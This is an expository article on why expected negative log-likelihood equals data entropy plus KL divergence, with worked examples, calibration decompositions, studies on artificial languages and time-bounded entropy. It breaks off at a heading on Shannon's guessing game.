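# Expected negative log-likelihood as entropy plus KL divergence, and what it says about generative models

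## The identity, its proof and its units

Generative models are programs that produce text, images or sound. Many also assign a probability to every item they could produce. Developers train these models to assign higher probability to real examples, and usually test them by the probability they assign to new ones. The standard score is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the item that occurred. Lower scores are better. A language model that gave the next word a probability of 1/8 scores 3 bits for that word, and a model that gave it a probability of 1 scores zero.

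Averaged over the data, the NLL equals the entropy of the data plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data to the model. The entropy measures how unpredictable the data remain even to someone who knows the exact process behind them. The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. Better modelling can reduce the KL divergence but not the entropy. A test gives only the sum, so finding out how good a model is, rather than just whether it beats another, requires separating the two terms.

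In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) introduced entropy to work out how much channel capacity a source of messages needs. In *On information and sufficiency*, Kullback and Leibler (1951) generalised Shannon's definition of information. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures*, the divergence named after them was a tool for discrimination, which in statistics means telling statistical populations apart.

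### Derivation and proof

The source is the process that produces the data. It produces item x with probability p(x), and the model gives x probability q(x). For now, the items are discrete, such as letters or words. The NLL of x under the model is −log q(x). The logarithm follows from three requirements that Oberhauser (2018) sets for a measure of surprise in the Oxford lecture notes *B8.4 Information Theory*. The measure must vary continuously with probability, fall as probability rises, and add up over independent events. Only −log meets all three, up to a constant factor, which is equivalent to a choice of base.

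Three averages follow, each weighted by the true probabilities p:

Entropy: H(p) = Σ p(x) · [−log p(x)]

Cross-entropy: E_p[−log q(x)] = Σ p(x) · [−log q(x)]

KL divergence: KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) · log [p(x) / q(x)]

Items with p(x) = 0 contribute nothing to any of the sums. Cross-entropy is another name for the expected NLL, and entropy is the expected NLL when the model's probabilities equal the source's.

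To get the identity, take the NLL of a single item and add and subtract log p(x):

−log q(x) = −log p(x) + log [p(x) / q(x)]

This holds for every item separately. Averaging both sides with weights p(x) gives

**E_p[−log q(x)] = H(p) + KL(p‖q)**

So far this is bookkeeping, and it would work for any pair of quantities that someone cared to add and subtract. What makes the split useful is Gibbs' inequality: the KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the model matches the source exactly. The textbook proof goes through Jensen's inequality for convex functions. A more elementary one needs only the fact that ln t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, with equality at t = 1 alone. (The line t − 1 touches the logarithm's curve at that point and lies above it everywhere else.) Put t = q(x)/p(x), and sum over the items that the source can produce:

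−KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) · ln [q(x) / p(x)] ≤ Σ p(x) · [q(x)/p(x) − 1] = Σ q(x) − 1 ≤ 0

The last step holds because the model's probabilities for those items add up to at most 1. Equality requires q(x) = p(x) for each of them. If q(x) is zero for an item the source produces, the KL divergence is infinite and the inequality holds trivially.

The expected NLL is therefore never lower than the entropy, and only a perfect model reaches that minimum. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probabilities. Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning*, analyse learning in terms of the KL divergence instead of the loss because the divergence has a minimum of zero. The two differ by a constant, so minimising one minimises the other.

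Programmers use "cross-entropy loss" for the NLL of one training example. *Entropy, Information, Cross-Entropy & ML as Minimal Description Length* (Toussaint, 2024) shows why the name fits. If we treat the recorded answer as a distribution with probability 1 on that answer, the cross-entropy reduces to −log q of the answer. The name can cause confusion because this distribution has zero entropy, whereas the entropy in the identity is that of the source. When the source is random, its entropy is above zero, so even a perfect model cannot bring the expected loss to zero.

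### A four-letter example

An example source in Shannon's paper emits the letters A, B, C and D independently, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Suppose the model assigns each letter probability 1/4.

| Letter | p | NLL under p (bits) | q | NLL under q (bits) | Excess (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 | 2 | +1 |
| B | 1/4 | 2 | 1/4 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 1/8 | 3 | 1/4 | 2 | −1 |
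| D | 1/8 | 3 | 1/4 | 2 | −1 |
| Average, weighted by p | | 1.75 | | 2 | 0.25 |

The entropy is 1.75 bits, the cross-entropy 2 bits and the KL divergence 0.25 bits. The uniform model scores better than the true probabilities on C and D. Gibbs' inequality guarantees only that no model scores better than the true probabilities on average, so a wrong model can easily score better on particular items.

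A perfect model of a source that emits the four letters equally often would also score 2 bits, so the score alone doesn't distinguish that case from a flawed model of Shannon's source.

If the model is instead (1/2, 1/4, 1/4, 0), it has A and B exactly right but gives D's probability to C. D turns up one time in eight and its NLL is −log 0, so the expected score is infinite. Replacing the zero with a small probability makes the expected score finite, but it can still be high. If the model takes 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, from C and gives it to D, each D has an NLL of 20 bits and the average is about 3.75 bits, far worse than the uniform model, which had learned nothing about the source. A short test can miss the problem, because ten letters from this source contain no D about 26% of the time, and the model with the zero scores very well on such a sample.

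The order of the two distributions matters for the same reason. Oberhauser compares a source that emits 0 and 1 equally often with one that always emits 0. If the fair source supplies the data and the always-0 distribution is the model, the KL divergence is infinite, because a single 1 refutes the model. Swap the roles and it is 1 bit: a run of zeros makes the fair model look worse and worse but never rules it out. The NLL always puts the data first and the model second, since the average runs over what the source produces. It therefore punishes a model severely for giving almost no probability to things that happen. Probability spent on things that never happen costs something only because less is left for the rest. (Asymmetry does not show up in every case. For the four-letter source and the uniform model the KL divergence happens to be 0.25 bits in both directions.)

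### Entropy as code length, KL as waste

Both terms have a concrete meaning in data compression. A binary code replaces each letter with a string of 0s and 1s, called a codeword. If no codeword is the beginning of another, a receiver can split the stream back into letters without separators. For the four-letter source with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛, Shannon gives the code A = 0, B = 10, C = 110, D = 111, which assigns the shortest codeword to the most common letter. The average length is ½·1 + ¼·2 + ⅛·3 + ⅛·3 = 1.75 digits per letter, equal to the entropy.

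No uniquely decodable code has an average length below the entropy, because the Kraft–McMillan inequality limits how short the codewords can be. Their lengths ℓ(x) must satisfy Σ 2^(−ℓ(x)) ≤ 1, so shortening one codeword leaves less of this total for the others. Every such code therefore defines a probability model with q(x) proportional to 2^(−ℓ(x)). Oberhauser shows that the average length exceeds the entropy by KL(p‖q) plus a penalty when the sum is less than 1, and neither amount can be negative.

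A person who assumed the four letters were equally likely would give each a two-digit codeword and use 2 digits per letter. The extra 0.25 digits per letter is the KL divergence, which adds up to 250,000 unnecessary digits over a million letters. Weissman, Ochoa and Tatwawadi (2016) call it the "cost of mismatch" in their Stanford lecture notes, *EE 376A*.

The fit is exact here because all the probabilities are powers of one half. In general −log₂ q(x) is not a whole number, but a codeword's length must be, so Oberhauser's theorem gives a range for the average length of a code built from the wrong distribution q. The average is at least H(p) + KL(p‖q) and less than H(p) + KL(p‖q) + 1 digits. Coding letters in blocks spreads the rounding over the whole block. For example, Weissman and colleagues take a source with probabilities 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15, whose entropy is about 1.181 bits. The best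 code for single letters averages 1.3 digits per letter, and the best code for pairs averages 1.1975.

### Sequences and next-token loss

Language models do not assign a probability to a whole text in one step. They work through it one token at a time, a token being a chunk of text such as a word or part of a word, and give probabilities for each token given everything before it. The product of these conditional probabilities is the probability of the text, so its NLL is the sum of the NLLs of the tokens. The identity applies at every position:

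E[−log q(next | past)] = H(next | past) + E[KL(p(· | past) ‖ q(· | past))]

H(next | past) is the conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about the next token once the past is known. The KL term compares the source's and the model's next-token probabilities after each possible past and averages the results. The conditional entropies sum over positions to the entropy of the whole text, and the conditional KL terms sum to the KL divergence between the two distributions over whole texts. Both results are called the chain rule. The pasts are drawn from the source, so the model's predictions after a passage the source would never produce don't affect the score.

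Another of Shannon's artificial sources is a good test case. It emits the letters A, B and C, and each letter depends on the one before. The letter after A is B with probability 4/5 or C with probability 1/5. The letter after B is A or B with equal probability. The letter after C is A, B or C with probabilities 1/2, 2/5 and 1/10. In the long run, A, B and C make up 9/27, 16/27 and 2/27 of the text. The entropy of the next letter given the previous one is about 0.93 bits.

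A model that has these long-run frequencies exactly right but ignores the previous letter has an expected NLL of about 1.25 bits, of which 0.32 bits is conditional KL. The KL divergence varies with the context. It is 0.63 bits after an A, where knowing the previous letter helps most, 0.17 after a B and 0.11 after a C. The model's probabilities are still correct for letters in general. It gives B a probability of 16/27 every time, and over a long text B turns up 16/27 of the time. All of its KL divergence is missing information, which a model that used the previous letter could recover.

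The floor also depends on how much of the past counts as known. Shannon proved that the conditional entropy of the next symbol, given the N − 1 symbols before it, never rises as N grows and converges to a limit, the entropy rate of the source. A model that uses only the previous hundred characters cannot have an expected loss below the conditional entropy given those characters. If the entropy rate is taken as the floor instead, the model's KL divergence includes the extra loss from ignoring earlier text that would have improved its predictions.

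### Estimating from a test set

Nobody can compute E_p[−log q(x)] for real text or photographs, because p is unknown. Testers estimate it with a test set: they draw N fresh items from the source and average their NLLs. By the law of large numbers, this average approaches the cross-entropy as N grows. If the items are independent and their NLLs have standard deviation s, the standard error of the average is about s/√N. For a model with the right probabilities for the four-letter source, s is 0.83 bits, so a test set of 10,000 letters gives a standard error of about 0.008 bits.

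The items must be new to the model, because a model that has memorised its training examples can give each of them a probability near 1 and score far below the entropy on them. This does not contradict Gibbs' inequality, which concerns the average over everything the source might produce. The items should also be independent, but neighbouring words in a document are not, so a standard error computed over whole documents is safer than one computed over tokens. One very long text can replace many short ones only if the source is ergodic, meaning roughly that a long enough stretch is representative of everything the source produces. Shannon assumed ergodicity unless he stated otherwise.

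Even a perfect estimate of the cross-entropy is an estimate of a sum. Since the KL divergence cannot be negative, one model's score gives an upper bound on the entropy, up to sampling error, and says nothing about how far below the score the entropy lies. (This is how people have arrived at upper bounds for the entropy of English.) A second model on the same data helps a great deal with a different question. Subtract one score from the other and the entropy drops out:

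E_p[−log q₁(x)] − E_p[−log q₂(x)] = KL(p‖q₁) − KL(p‖q₂)

Suppose a tester compares the uniform model of the four letters with a second model whose probabilities are exactly right, though the tester doesn't know this. The uniform model's NLL minus the second model's is +1, 0, −1 or −1 bits, depending on the letter, and the expected difference is 0.25 bits. With 100 letters the standard error is 0.083 bits, so the measured difference is typically about three standard errors above zero. The tester can therefore rank the two models without knowing that the entropy is 1.75 bits. For real models, a paired comparison is often more precise than either score alone, because passages that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, and the shared difficulty cancels.

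The tester still cannot tell how much of the uniform model's error the rival has removed, because that depends on the entropy of the data. A drop in loss from 2 bits to 1.9 is a 5% reduction, but it removes 40% of the model's error if the entropy is 1.75 bits and 10% if the entropy is 1 bit. The entropy cancels only when both losses come from the same test data. Otherwise, the difference between the losses also includes the difference between the entropies of the data sets.

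### Nats, bits, perplexity and tokens

The base of the logarithm sets the unit. Base 2 gives bits, a word that Shannon credits to J. W. Tukey. Natural logarithms give what Shannon called natural units, now called nats, which most training software reports. One nat is 1/ln 2 bits, or about 1.443 bits.

Perplexity is the exponential of the average NLL per token, which is e to the power of the score in nats or 2 to the power of the score in bits. It is the number of equally likely options that would carry the same uncertainty, as Toussaint explains for the entropy. The uniform model of four letters has a perplexity of 4, and the source's own probabilities have a perplexity of 2^1.75, about 3.36. Exponentials turn sums into products, so the model's error multiplies the source's perplexity by 2^0.25, about 1.19, and 3.36 × 1.19 ≈ 4.

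For images, the usual unit is bits per dimension, which is the NLL of the image in bits divided by its number of colour values. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, so a gap of only 0.01 bits per dimension amounts to about 31 bits per image, or a factor of nearly two billion in the probability of a typical image. This assumes that colour values are whole numbers on a fixed scale. If a model treats them as continuous, the entropy can be negative and depends on the units of measurement.

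For text, the equivalent units are bits per character and bits per byte. Suppose a tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) splits a million-character text into 250,000 tokens, and a model averages 2.8 nats per token. The total is 700,000 nats, or about 1,010,000 bits, which is about 1.01 bits per character.

Now suppose a second model uses a tokenizer with longer tokens, 200,000 for the same text, and averages 3.3 nats on each. It looks worse per token, with a perplexity of 27 against 16. But its total is 660,000 nats, or 0.95 bits per character, so it gives the text a higher probability than the first model does. Each of its tokens covers more text, so there is more to predict per token. Scores per token are therefore comparable only between models that use the same tokenizer. Dividing the total by the number of characters or bytes puts both models on one scale, provided the same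 unit is used for both. In UTF-8, plain English text has one byte per character, while a Chinese character usually takes three.

Even then a small bias can remain. Most tokenizers could split the same string into tokens in several ways, such as one long token or two short ones, and the string's probability is the sum over all these splits. Testers normally score only the split that the tokenizer produces, so the bits per character they report can be too high but not too low.

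## Sources whose probabilities are known

A researcher who designs the source knows its true probabilities and can therefore compute the entropy and the KL divergence separately. A source with two symbols is enough to show the main ways a model can go wrong.

### A two-state chain

Consider a source that emits 0s and 1s and repeats its last symbol 90% of the time. In the long run half the symbols are 0s and half are 1s, but they come in runs that average ten symbols. Anyone who knows the rule and the last symbol is still uncertain about the next one by

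−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.469 bits

Older symbols don't help, so this is the entropy rate.

Model A gives 0 and 1 a probability of 1/2 each, whatever came before. It scores 1 bit per symbol, so its KL divergence is 0.531 bits. Model B uses the last symbol but overestimates how often it repeats, giving a repeat a probability of 0.99. It scores 0.014 bits on each repeat but 6.64 bits on each switch, and one symbol in ten is a switch. Its average is about 0.677 bits, so its KL divergence is 0.208 bits.

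Replacing every 0.99 in Model B's output with 0.9 and every 0.01 with 0.1 makes the model perfect. No correction to Model A's output can improve it, because the output is always 1/2. A correction could only produce another constant, and 1/2 is already the best constant.

### Missing information and calibration error

That difference gives a way to split the KL divergence. Let x be the past and y the next symbol, which has true probabilities p_x and model forecast q_x. All the pasts that lead to the same forecast form a group, and c is the actual frequencies of the next symbol within that group. A model is calibrated if c equals its forecast in every group, so that a symbol given a probability of 70% follows 70% of the time.

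For a single symbol, multiply and divide by c(y) inside the logarithm:

log [p_x(y) / q_x(y)] = log [p_x(y) / c(y)] + log [c(y) / q_x(y)]

Then average over everything the source produces. The left side becomes the KL divergence. In the last term, q_x and c are constant within a group and the symbols there occur with frequencies c, so the average over the group is KL(c‖q_x). The result is

**E[KL(p_x‖q_x)] = E[KL(p_x‖c)] + E[KL(c‖q_x)]**

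The first term on the right, the missing information, is the mutual information between the past and the next symbol given the forecast. It is the number of bits the past still provides about the next symbol once the forecast is known. The second term is the calibration error. Both terms are averages of KL divergences, so neither can be negative.

Model A has a single group, in which 0 and 1 are equally common. Its forecast is right for that group, so its calibration error is zero and all 0.531 bits are missing information. Model B has one group for pasts that end in 0 and another for pasts that end in 1. The next symbol depends only on the last one, so this grouping loses no information and all 0.208 bits are calibration error. The table also includes the exact model and two more flawed ones.

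| Forecast | Expected NLL (bits) | KL | Missing information | Calibration error | Entropy of the forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat with probability 0.9 (exact) | 0.469 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.469 |
| 50/50 always (A) | 1 | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0 | 1 |
| Repeat with probability 0.99 (B) | 0.677 | 0.208 | 0 | 0.208 | 0.081 |
| 0 with probability 0.8 always | 1.322 | 0.853 | 0.531 | 0.322 | 0.722 |
| Repeat with probability 0.7 | 0.637 | 0.168 | 0 | 0.168 | 0.881 |

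The idea comes from weather forecasting. In *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, Bröcker (2008) derived a decomposition that holds for any strictly proper score and any finite number of outcomes. DeGroot and Fienberg had found a similar one for two outcomes in 1982. In Bröcker's terms, the expected score is uncertainty (the entropy of the overall frequencies) minus resolution (the information that the forecasts carry about the outcome) plus reliability (the calibration error). This gives 1 − 0.531 + 0.208 = 0.677 bits for Model B and 1 − 0 + 0 = 1 bit for Model A. Missing information is a perfect forecaster's resolution minus the model's resolution.

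Bröcker points out that the long-run frequency of rain is always a reliable forecast but not a very informative one. He also warns that a score can rank a poorly calibrated forecaster below a less informed one. This would happen in the chain if Model B gave repeats a probability of 0.9999 instead of 0.99. It would then score 1.33 bits, worse than Model A, even though its forecasts would still identify the last symbol and Model A's do not.

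*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) uses the same probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1, to show that a perfectly calibrated forecast can lose much information. It also proves that recalibration, meaning any correction based only on the forecast, can reduce only the calibration error. To reduce the information loss, a developer has to change the model so that its forecasts retain more information about the past.

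Combining calibrated models can produce a miscalibrated one. The last row of the table is the average of Model A and the exact model. Both are calibrated, but their average gives repeats a probability of 0.7 when the true probability is 0.9. The average is still a much better model than A, so someone who compared the two by calibration alone would wrongly choose A.

The split is sensitive to tiny differences between forecasts. Suppose Model A gave repeats a probability of 0.51 instead of 0.5. Its KL divergence would fall only slightly, from 0.531 to 0.508 bits, but all of it would now count as calibration error, because one could infer the last symbol from the forecast. A language model outputs probabilities for tens of thousands of tokens and almost never produces exactly the same list for two different pasts, so the definition, taken literally, would count nearly all of its KL divergence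 as calibration error.

In practice, researchers fit a simple correction on one set of held-out data and measure how much it improves the score on another. The expected improvement cannot exceed the calibration error, so a small gain shows that simple corrections do not help much, but the calibration error in the strict sense could still be large.

### When predicted entropy equals the loss

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, restate the split for language models, with the context as x and the next token as y. If a model is calibrated, its expected loss equals the average entropy of its own forecasts:

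E[−log q_x(y)] = E[H(q_x)] = H(next | past) + missing information

The first equality holds because tokens within each group occur with exactly the frequencies the model forecasts, so the average NLL in the group is the entropy of the forecast. The second follows from the decomposition, because a calibrated model's KL divergence consists entirely of missing information.

A tester can compute the entropy of the forecasts without looking at which tokens followed. This entropy can match the measured loss even when the model has misestimated how unpredictable the text is and much of the loss is not noise. Model A's forecasts, for example, have an entropy of 1 bit and its loss is 1 bit, yet more than half of that loss is KL divergence. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues make the same point with a fully calibrated model that ignores the context and always predicts the overall frequencies of tokens.

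A mismatch between a model's loss and the average entropy of its forecasts is more informative than a match. Model B's forecasts have an average entropy of 0.081 bits, but its loss is 0.677 bits, so it is overconfident. A match does not prove calibration, because overconfidence in some places can offset underconfidence in others. For example, a model that gives repeats a probability of 0.7 after a 0 and 0.955 after a 1 has a loss and an average forecast entropy of about 0.57 bits each, but it is miscalibrated after both symbols and has a KL divergence of 0.10 bits.

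Agreement between the two numbers is therefore weak evidence about the size of the KL divergence. This is also true for real language models, for which Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that recalibration improved the loss by less than 0.34%. The comparison cannot detect the missing information, and measuring it requires the true probabilities or a better model.

### Neural networks trained on artificial languages

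Several groups have trained neural networks on languages with known probabilities so that they could measure the KL divergence directly. Borenstein, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *What Languages are Easy to Language-Model?*, used probabilistic finite-state automata. An automaton of this kind has a limited number of internal states. In each state it emits a symbol or ends the string, with fixed probabilities, and the symbol determines the next state. (The two-state chain is a simple example, apart from never ending.)

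They generated 2,100 random automata, each with between 2 and 16 states and between 2 and 16 symbols, and drew 20,000 strings from each. They trained about 15,000 language models on these strings, using either recurrent networks or Transformers, the design behind current language models. For each model, they estimated the cross-entropy from samples and subtracted the automaton's entropy, which they computed exactly.

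The strongest predictors of the KL divergence for both kinds of network were the average length of the strings and the automaton's rank, which is the number of independent patterns needed to produce the log-probabilities of the next symbol across all its states. Borenstein and colleagues prove that a network can match the automaton exactly only if its hidden state, the list of numbers in which it summarises the past, is at least as long as the rank. A smaller network will have some KL divergence however much data it is trained on. A network that is large enough may still fail to match the automaton exactly, because it also has to track which state the automaton is in.

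In their regression for recurrent networks, the coefficient for entropy was −0.88, with a standard error of 0.22. With the other properties held constant, languages with higher entropy had a lower KL divergence, so the networks fitted them better even though higher entropy raises the minimum loss. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) reports 37,800 training runs on small artificial languages. Because entropy differed between the languages, it also compares cross-entropy minus entropy instead of the raw loss.

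In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) built a source closer to English than random automata by training a network with the GPT-2-medium architecture on 1.5 million sentences from the web. They treated the sentences it generated as the language to learn. Because the source was itself a language model, they could compute the exact probability of every sentence. They trained new networks on a million generated sentences and tested them on 500,000 fresh ones by comparing each sentence's log-probability under the new network with its true log-probability.

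The model's log-probability minus the true log-probability, averaged over sentences from the language, is minus the KL divergence. Gibbs' inequality therefore guarantees that any imperfect model underestimates log-probabilities on average. LeBrun and colleagues report that the networks did so systematically, but their other results are more informative. The underestimation affected most sentences and was worse for rarer ones. Rare sentences tend to be long, and small errors on each token add up, but the error on long sentences was larger than this would explain.

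They also found that some of the missing probability had gone to damaged sentences. They took test sentences and applied up to 30 random edits to each, swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens. The network gave the heavily damaged sentences more probability than the source did. A test set drawn from the source would almost never contain such sentences, so the loss reflects this error only indirectly.

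GPT-2-medium improved with more training data. Its perplexity on new sentences from the artificial language was 25.4 after training on the fixed set of a million sentences and 21.6 after 30 million fresh ones. If these averages are read as ordinary perplexities, its KL divergence fell by about 0.16 nats per token, since the entropy of the language stayed the same. The error then levelled off above zero. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, had a perplexity of 35.0 after the 30 million sentences, so its KL divergence was about 0.48 nats per token higher than GPT-2-medium's.

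In another experiment LeBrun and colleagues varied the temperature, a setting that makes the source's choices more predictable when it is low and more random when it is high. They trained a separate GPT-2-medium network on the output at each temperature:

| Temperature of the source | Perplexity of the trained network on that source |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 11.6 |
| 0.85 | 25.4 |
| 1.00 | 75.3 |
| 1.15 | 290.7 |

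For sentences of equal true probability, the networks trained at higher temperatures had smaller errors across nearly the whole range of probabilities, even though the network trained at the lowest temperature had by far the best perplexity. This fits with the negative coefficient that Borenstein and colleagues found for entropy. It does not quite prove that the higher-temperature networks had lower overall KL divergence, because a source at a high temperature produces more of the rare sentences on which networks do worst.

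The source in this study belonged to the same family of networks as most of the learners, and LeBrun and colleagues expected this to make it easier to learn than a natural language. Errors on real text could therefore be larger.

Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models*, found a way to compare KL divergences on real English without knowing its entropy. They rearranged the symbols in each string by fixed, reversible rules, such as reversing the order or moving every other symbol to the front. Because the rules are reversible, the rearranged text has the same entropy as the original, and its length is also unchanged. If a network has a higher expected loss on the rearranged text, the whole difference is therefore KL divergence. The losses can be compared here, although losses on different data sets generally cannot.

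The networks did worse on versions where the few preceding symbols gave less information about the next one. Someya and colleagues measured this with the conditional entropy of the next symbol given a short stretch of the past, the quantity Shannon used to define the entropy rate. In a second experiment with automata, the KL divergence of Transformers rose with the conditional entropy given the two preceding symbols. How hard a source is to learn therefore depends on both its entropy rate and how far back a model has to look for the information that reduces its uncertainty.

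If the source is known, we can also find where in the language the KL divergence arises. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (2026) splits the total by automaton state. Each state's share is the sum of the next-symbol divergences over all pasts that lead to it, each weighted by the probability of that past. For Model A, the two states contribute equally. In a larger automaton, an uneven split would show which transitions a network had failed to learn.

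### A pseudorandom generator

In all these examples, a better model could have learned what a model with a large KL divergence missed. In practice, this is not true of some sources, such as pseudorandom generators. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a random seed into a much longer string that looks random. Suppose a generator turns a 256-bit seed, chosen by 256 tosses of a fair coin, into a million bits.

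The program adds no randomness of its own, so it has at most 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs, and the entropy of the million-bit string is at most 256 bits. A model could reach the minimum expected negative log-likelihood, which equals this entropy, by running the generator on every seed and giving each output a probability in proportion to the number of seeds that produce it. But 2²⁵⁶ is about 10⁷⁷, and no computer could ever try that many seeds.

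Any model that runs in a reasonable time scores about a million bits. By definition, no efficient program can tell a secure generator's outputs from coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage. Suppose an efficient model scored 900,000 bits or less on typical outputs. It would then give each of them a probability of at least 2^(−900,000). Probabilities add up to 1, so at most 2^(900,000) strings can have a probability that high, which is a fraction of 2^(−100,000) of all million-bit strings. A truly random string would practically never be among them. Someone could therefore recognise the generator's outputs by checking what probability the model gives them, which contradicts the generator's security.

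Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) make this argument precise in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. If no efficient program can tell a generator's n-bit outputs from random strings with an advantage greater than ε, then the expected NLL of any efficient model is at least n − 2 − nε bits. If ε were one in a billion, the minimum for a million bits would be about 999,998. The theorem concerns generators whose seeds grow without limit, so applying it to a 256-bit seed means assuming that no program as large and fast as the model can tell this particular generator's outputs from random strings. No one has proven that secure generators exist, although modern cryptography depends on them.

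The loss is about 1,000,000 bits and the entropy is at most 256, so by the identity the KL divergence is at least about 999,744. These values would usually indicate an extremely bad model of a nearly predictable source, but under every efficient test the data would look like pure noise and the model would look perfect. A model that gives each bit a probability of 1/2 is as good as calibrated, and the entropy of its forecasts equals its loss, as for Model A. Almost all of its KL divergence is missing information, but unlike with Model A, nobody can feasibly extract it. Larger networks would not improve the score, so a floor fitted to a curve of loss against scale would be about a million bits instead of 256.

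### Time-bounded entropy and epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues propose to change the definitions so that they reflect what an observer with limited computing power can predict. They consider programs that can calculate the probability of any data set, and draw samples from the same distribution, within a time limit T. Among these programs they choose the one that gives the shortest total description of the data X:

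P* = the program P that minimises |P| + E[−log₂ P(X)]

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the second part is its expected NLL on the whole data set. The new quantities are the values of these two parts at the minimum. The **time-bounded entropy** H_T(X) is the expected NLL under P*, and is meant to measure what looks random to the observer. The **epiplexity** S_T(X), short for "epistemic complexity", is the length of P*, and is meant to measure the structure the observer can learn.

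Because the program's length counts toward the total description, P* depends on the amount of data. Suppose a program for the two-state chain needs 100 more bits than one for a fair coin. The chain program saves 0.531 bits per symbol, so its total description becomes shorter after about 190 symbols. For a shorter sequence, P* is the coin program and the time-bounded entropy is 1 bit per symbol. For a longer one, P* is the chain program and the entropy falls to 0.469 bits per symbol. Time-bounded entropy is therefore not quite a lower bound on the loss of every fast program, since a fast but very long program can have a lower loss than P* and still give a longer total description.

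For the generator, the definitions give the answer that intuition suggests. Its time-bounded entropy is within a constant of a million bits, and its epiplexity is tiny, because the best efficient program just treats every bit as a coin toss. The original identity still holds, with

H_T(X) = H(X) + KL(p‖P*)

The new definition attributes nearly a million bits of KL divergence to the apparent randomness of the data instead of to the model's error.

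Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate both quantities with neural networks. They train networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and pick the combination with the shortest total description for each computing budget. The estimate of the time-bounded entropy is the chosen network's loss on held-out data, scaled up to the whole data set. For the length of the program they avoid counting the network's weights directly, since that would greatly overstate how much a large network has learned from little data. They use one of two other methods:

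- **Prequential coding** takes the area between the training loss curve and the final loss. If the loss on the chain fell in a straight line from 1 bit to 0.469 over the first 1,000 symbols and then stayed there, the estimate would be about 265 bits. Any ordinary training run supplies the necessary data, but the method is heuristic and does not guarantee that a program of that length exists within the time limit.
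- **Requential coding** trains a student network on data sampled from a teacher network, and adds up the KL divergence from teacher to student at each step. The sum is approximately the length of an explicit code from which someone could reconstruct the student. It is more rigorous, but typically 2 to 10 times slower.

The prequential estimate is usually several times larger than the requential one, but the two tend to rank data sets similarly. Comparisons between data sets are therefore more reliable than the absolute values.

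In one experiment, Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step a fixed rule updates each cell from its own value and those of its two neighbours. They gave Transformers a row of 64 cells and trained them to predict the row 48 steps later, for three different rules. The first row determines the final row, so the true conditional entropy is zero and all the loss is KL divergence. Under rule 15 the loss quickly fell to its minimum. Under rule 30 the networks made no progress, and the data had high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. Under rule 54 the loss kept falling slowly as computing power increased, and the epiplexity was high. The Shannon entropy is the same in all three cases.

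In a smaller version of the task, Finzi and colleagues ran rule 30 for only four steps on 32 cells and hid the first h cells from the network, with h between 0 and 5. The loss eventually converged to h bits, the uncertainty due to the hidden cells, so the networks learned to predict almost perfectly. But the computation needed to remove the KL divergence grew exponentially with h, as expected if the network were in effect trying all 2^h possibilities and discarding those that did not fit. Trying every possibility is manageable with five hidden bits, which leave 32, but a 256-bit seed leaves about 10⁷⁷.

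They also applied the method to natural data, with a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. Web text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess games, and small images had the least. For the images, the best network in the experiment left more than 99% of the total description as loss. The method counts this share as random information, but it is not necessarily noise in Shannon's sense.

Finzi and colleagues propose splitting the complexity of data into two quantities, because a random string and a chess archive can both be hard to predict while only the archive contains much to learn. Both quantities depend on the time limit as well as the data, so neither is intrinsic to the data, although the entropy term is sometimes called the data's "intrinsic complexity". In a further experiment with rule 54, the estimated epiplexity rose with computing power at first, as networks learned more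 elaborate shortcuts. It then dropped abruptly once there was enough power to simulate the rule step by step, which takes only a short program.

Shannon's conditional entropy is also relative, but to the available information rather than to computation. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado stress that the irreducible part of a loss is irreducible only for a given set of inputs. If tosses of a hidden coin decided when the two-state chain switched, giving the model a record of them would lower the minimum loss from 0.469 bits to zero. The chain's designer can specify exactly which inputs the model receives, but for real data that choice is part of the definition of the entropy.

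The main weakness of the new definitions is that the measured time-bounded entropy is the loss of a trained network, so it reflects only what one family of methods achieved with a given budget. Another program might achieve a much lower loss in the same time, unless a cryptographic assumption rules this out. If someone found a fast way to recover the generator's seed, the Shannon entropy of its output would still be at most 256 bits, but we would learn that its time-bounded entropy had always been far below a million bits.

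## Printed English and the upper bounds on its entropy

Nobody knows the true probabilities behind printed English, so researchers use a predictor's loss as an upper bound on the entropy of English. Since the 1950s they have lowered this bound by finding better predictors, and for decades people were the best predictors.

*Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (Shannon, 1951) begins with frequency tables. With an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, each character would carry log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits, if all were equally likely. Using letter frequencies reduces this to 4.03 bits, pair frequencies to 3.32 and triple frequencies to about 3.1. Tables of much longer strings are impractical, because there are about 2 × 10¹⁴ possible strings of ten characters and most of them never occur in any sample. But English speakers know a great deal about the language's statistics, and Shannon found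 a way to measure that knowledge.

### Shannon's guessing game

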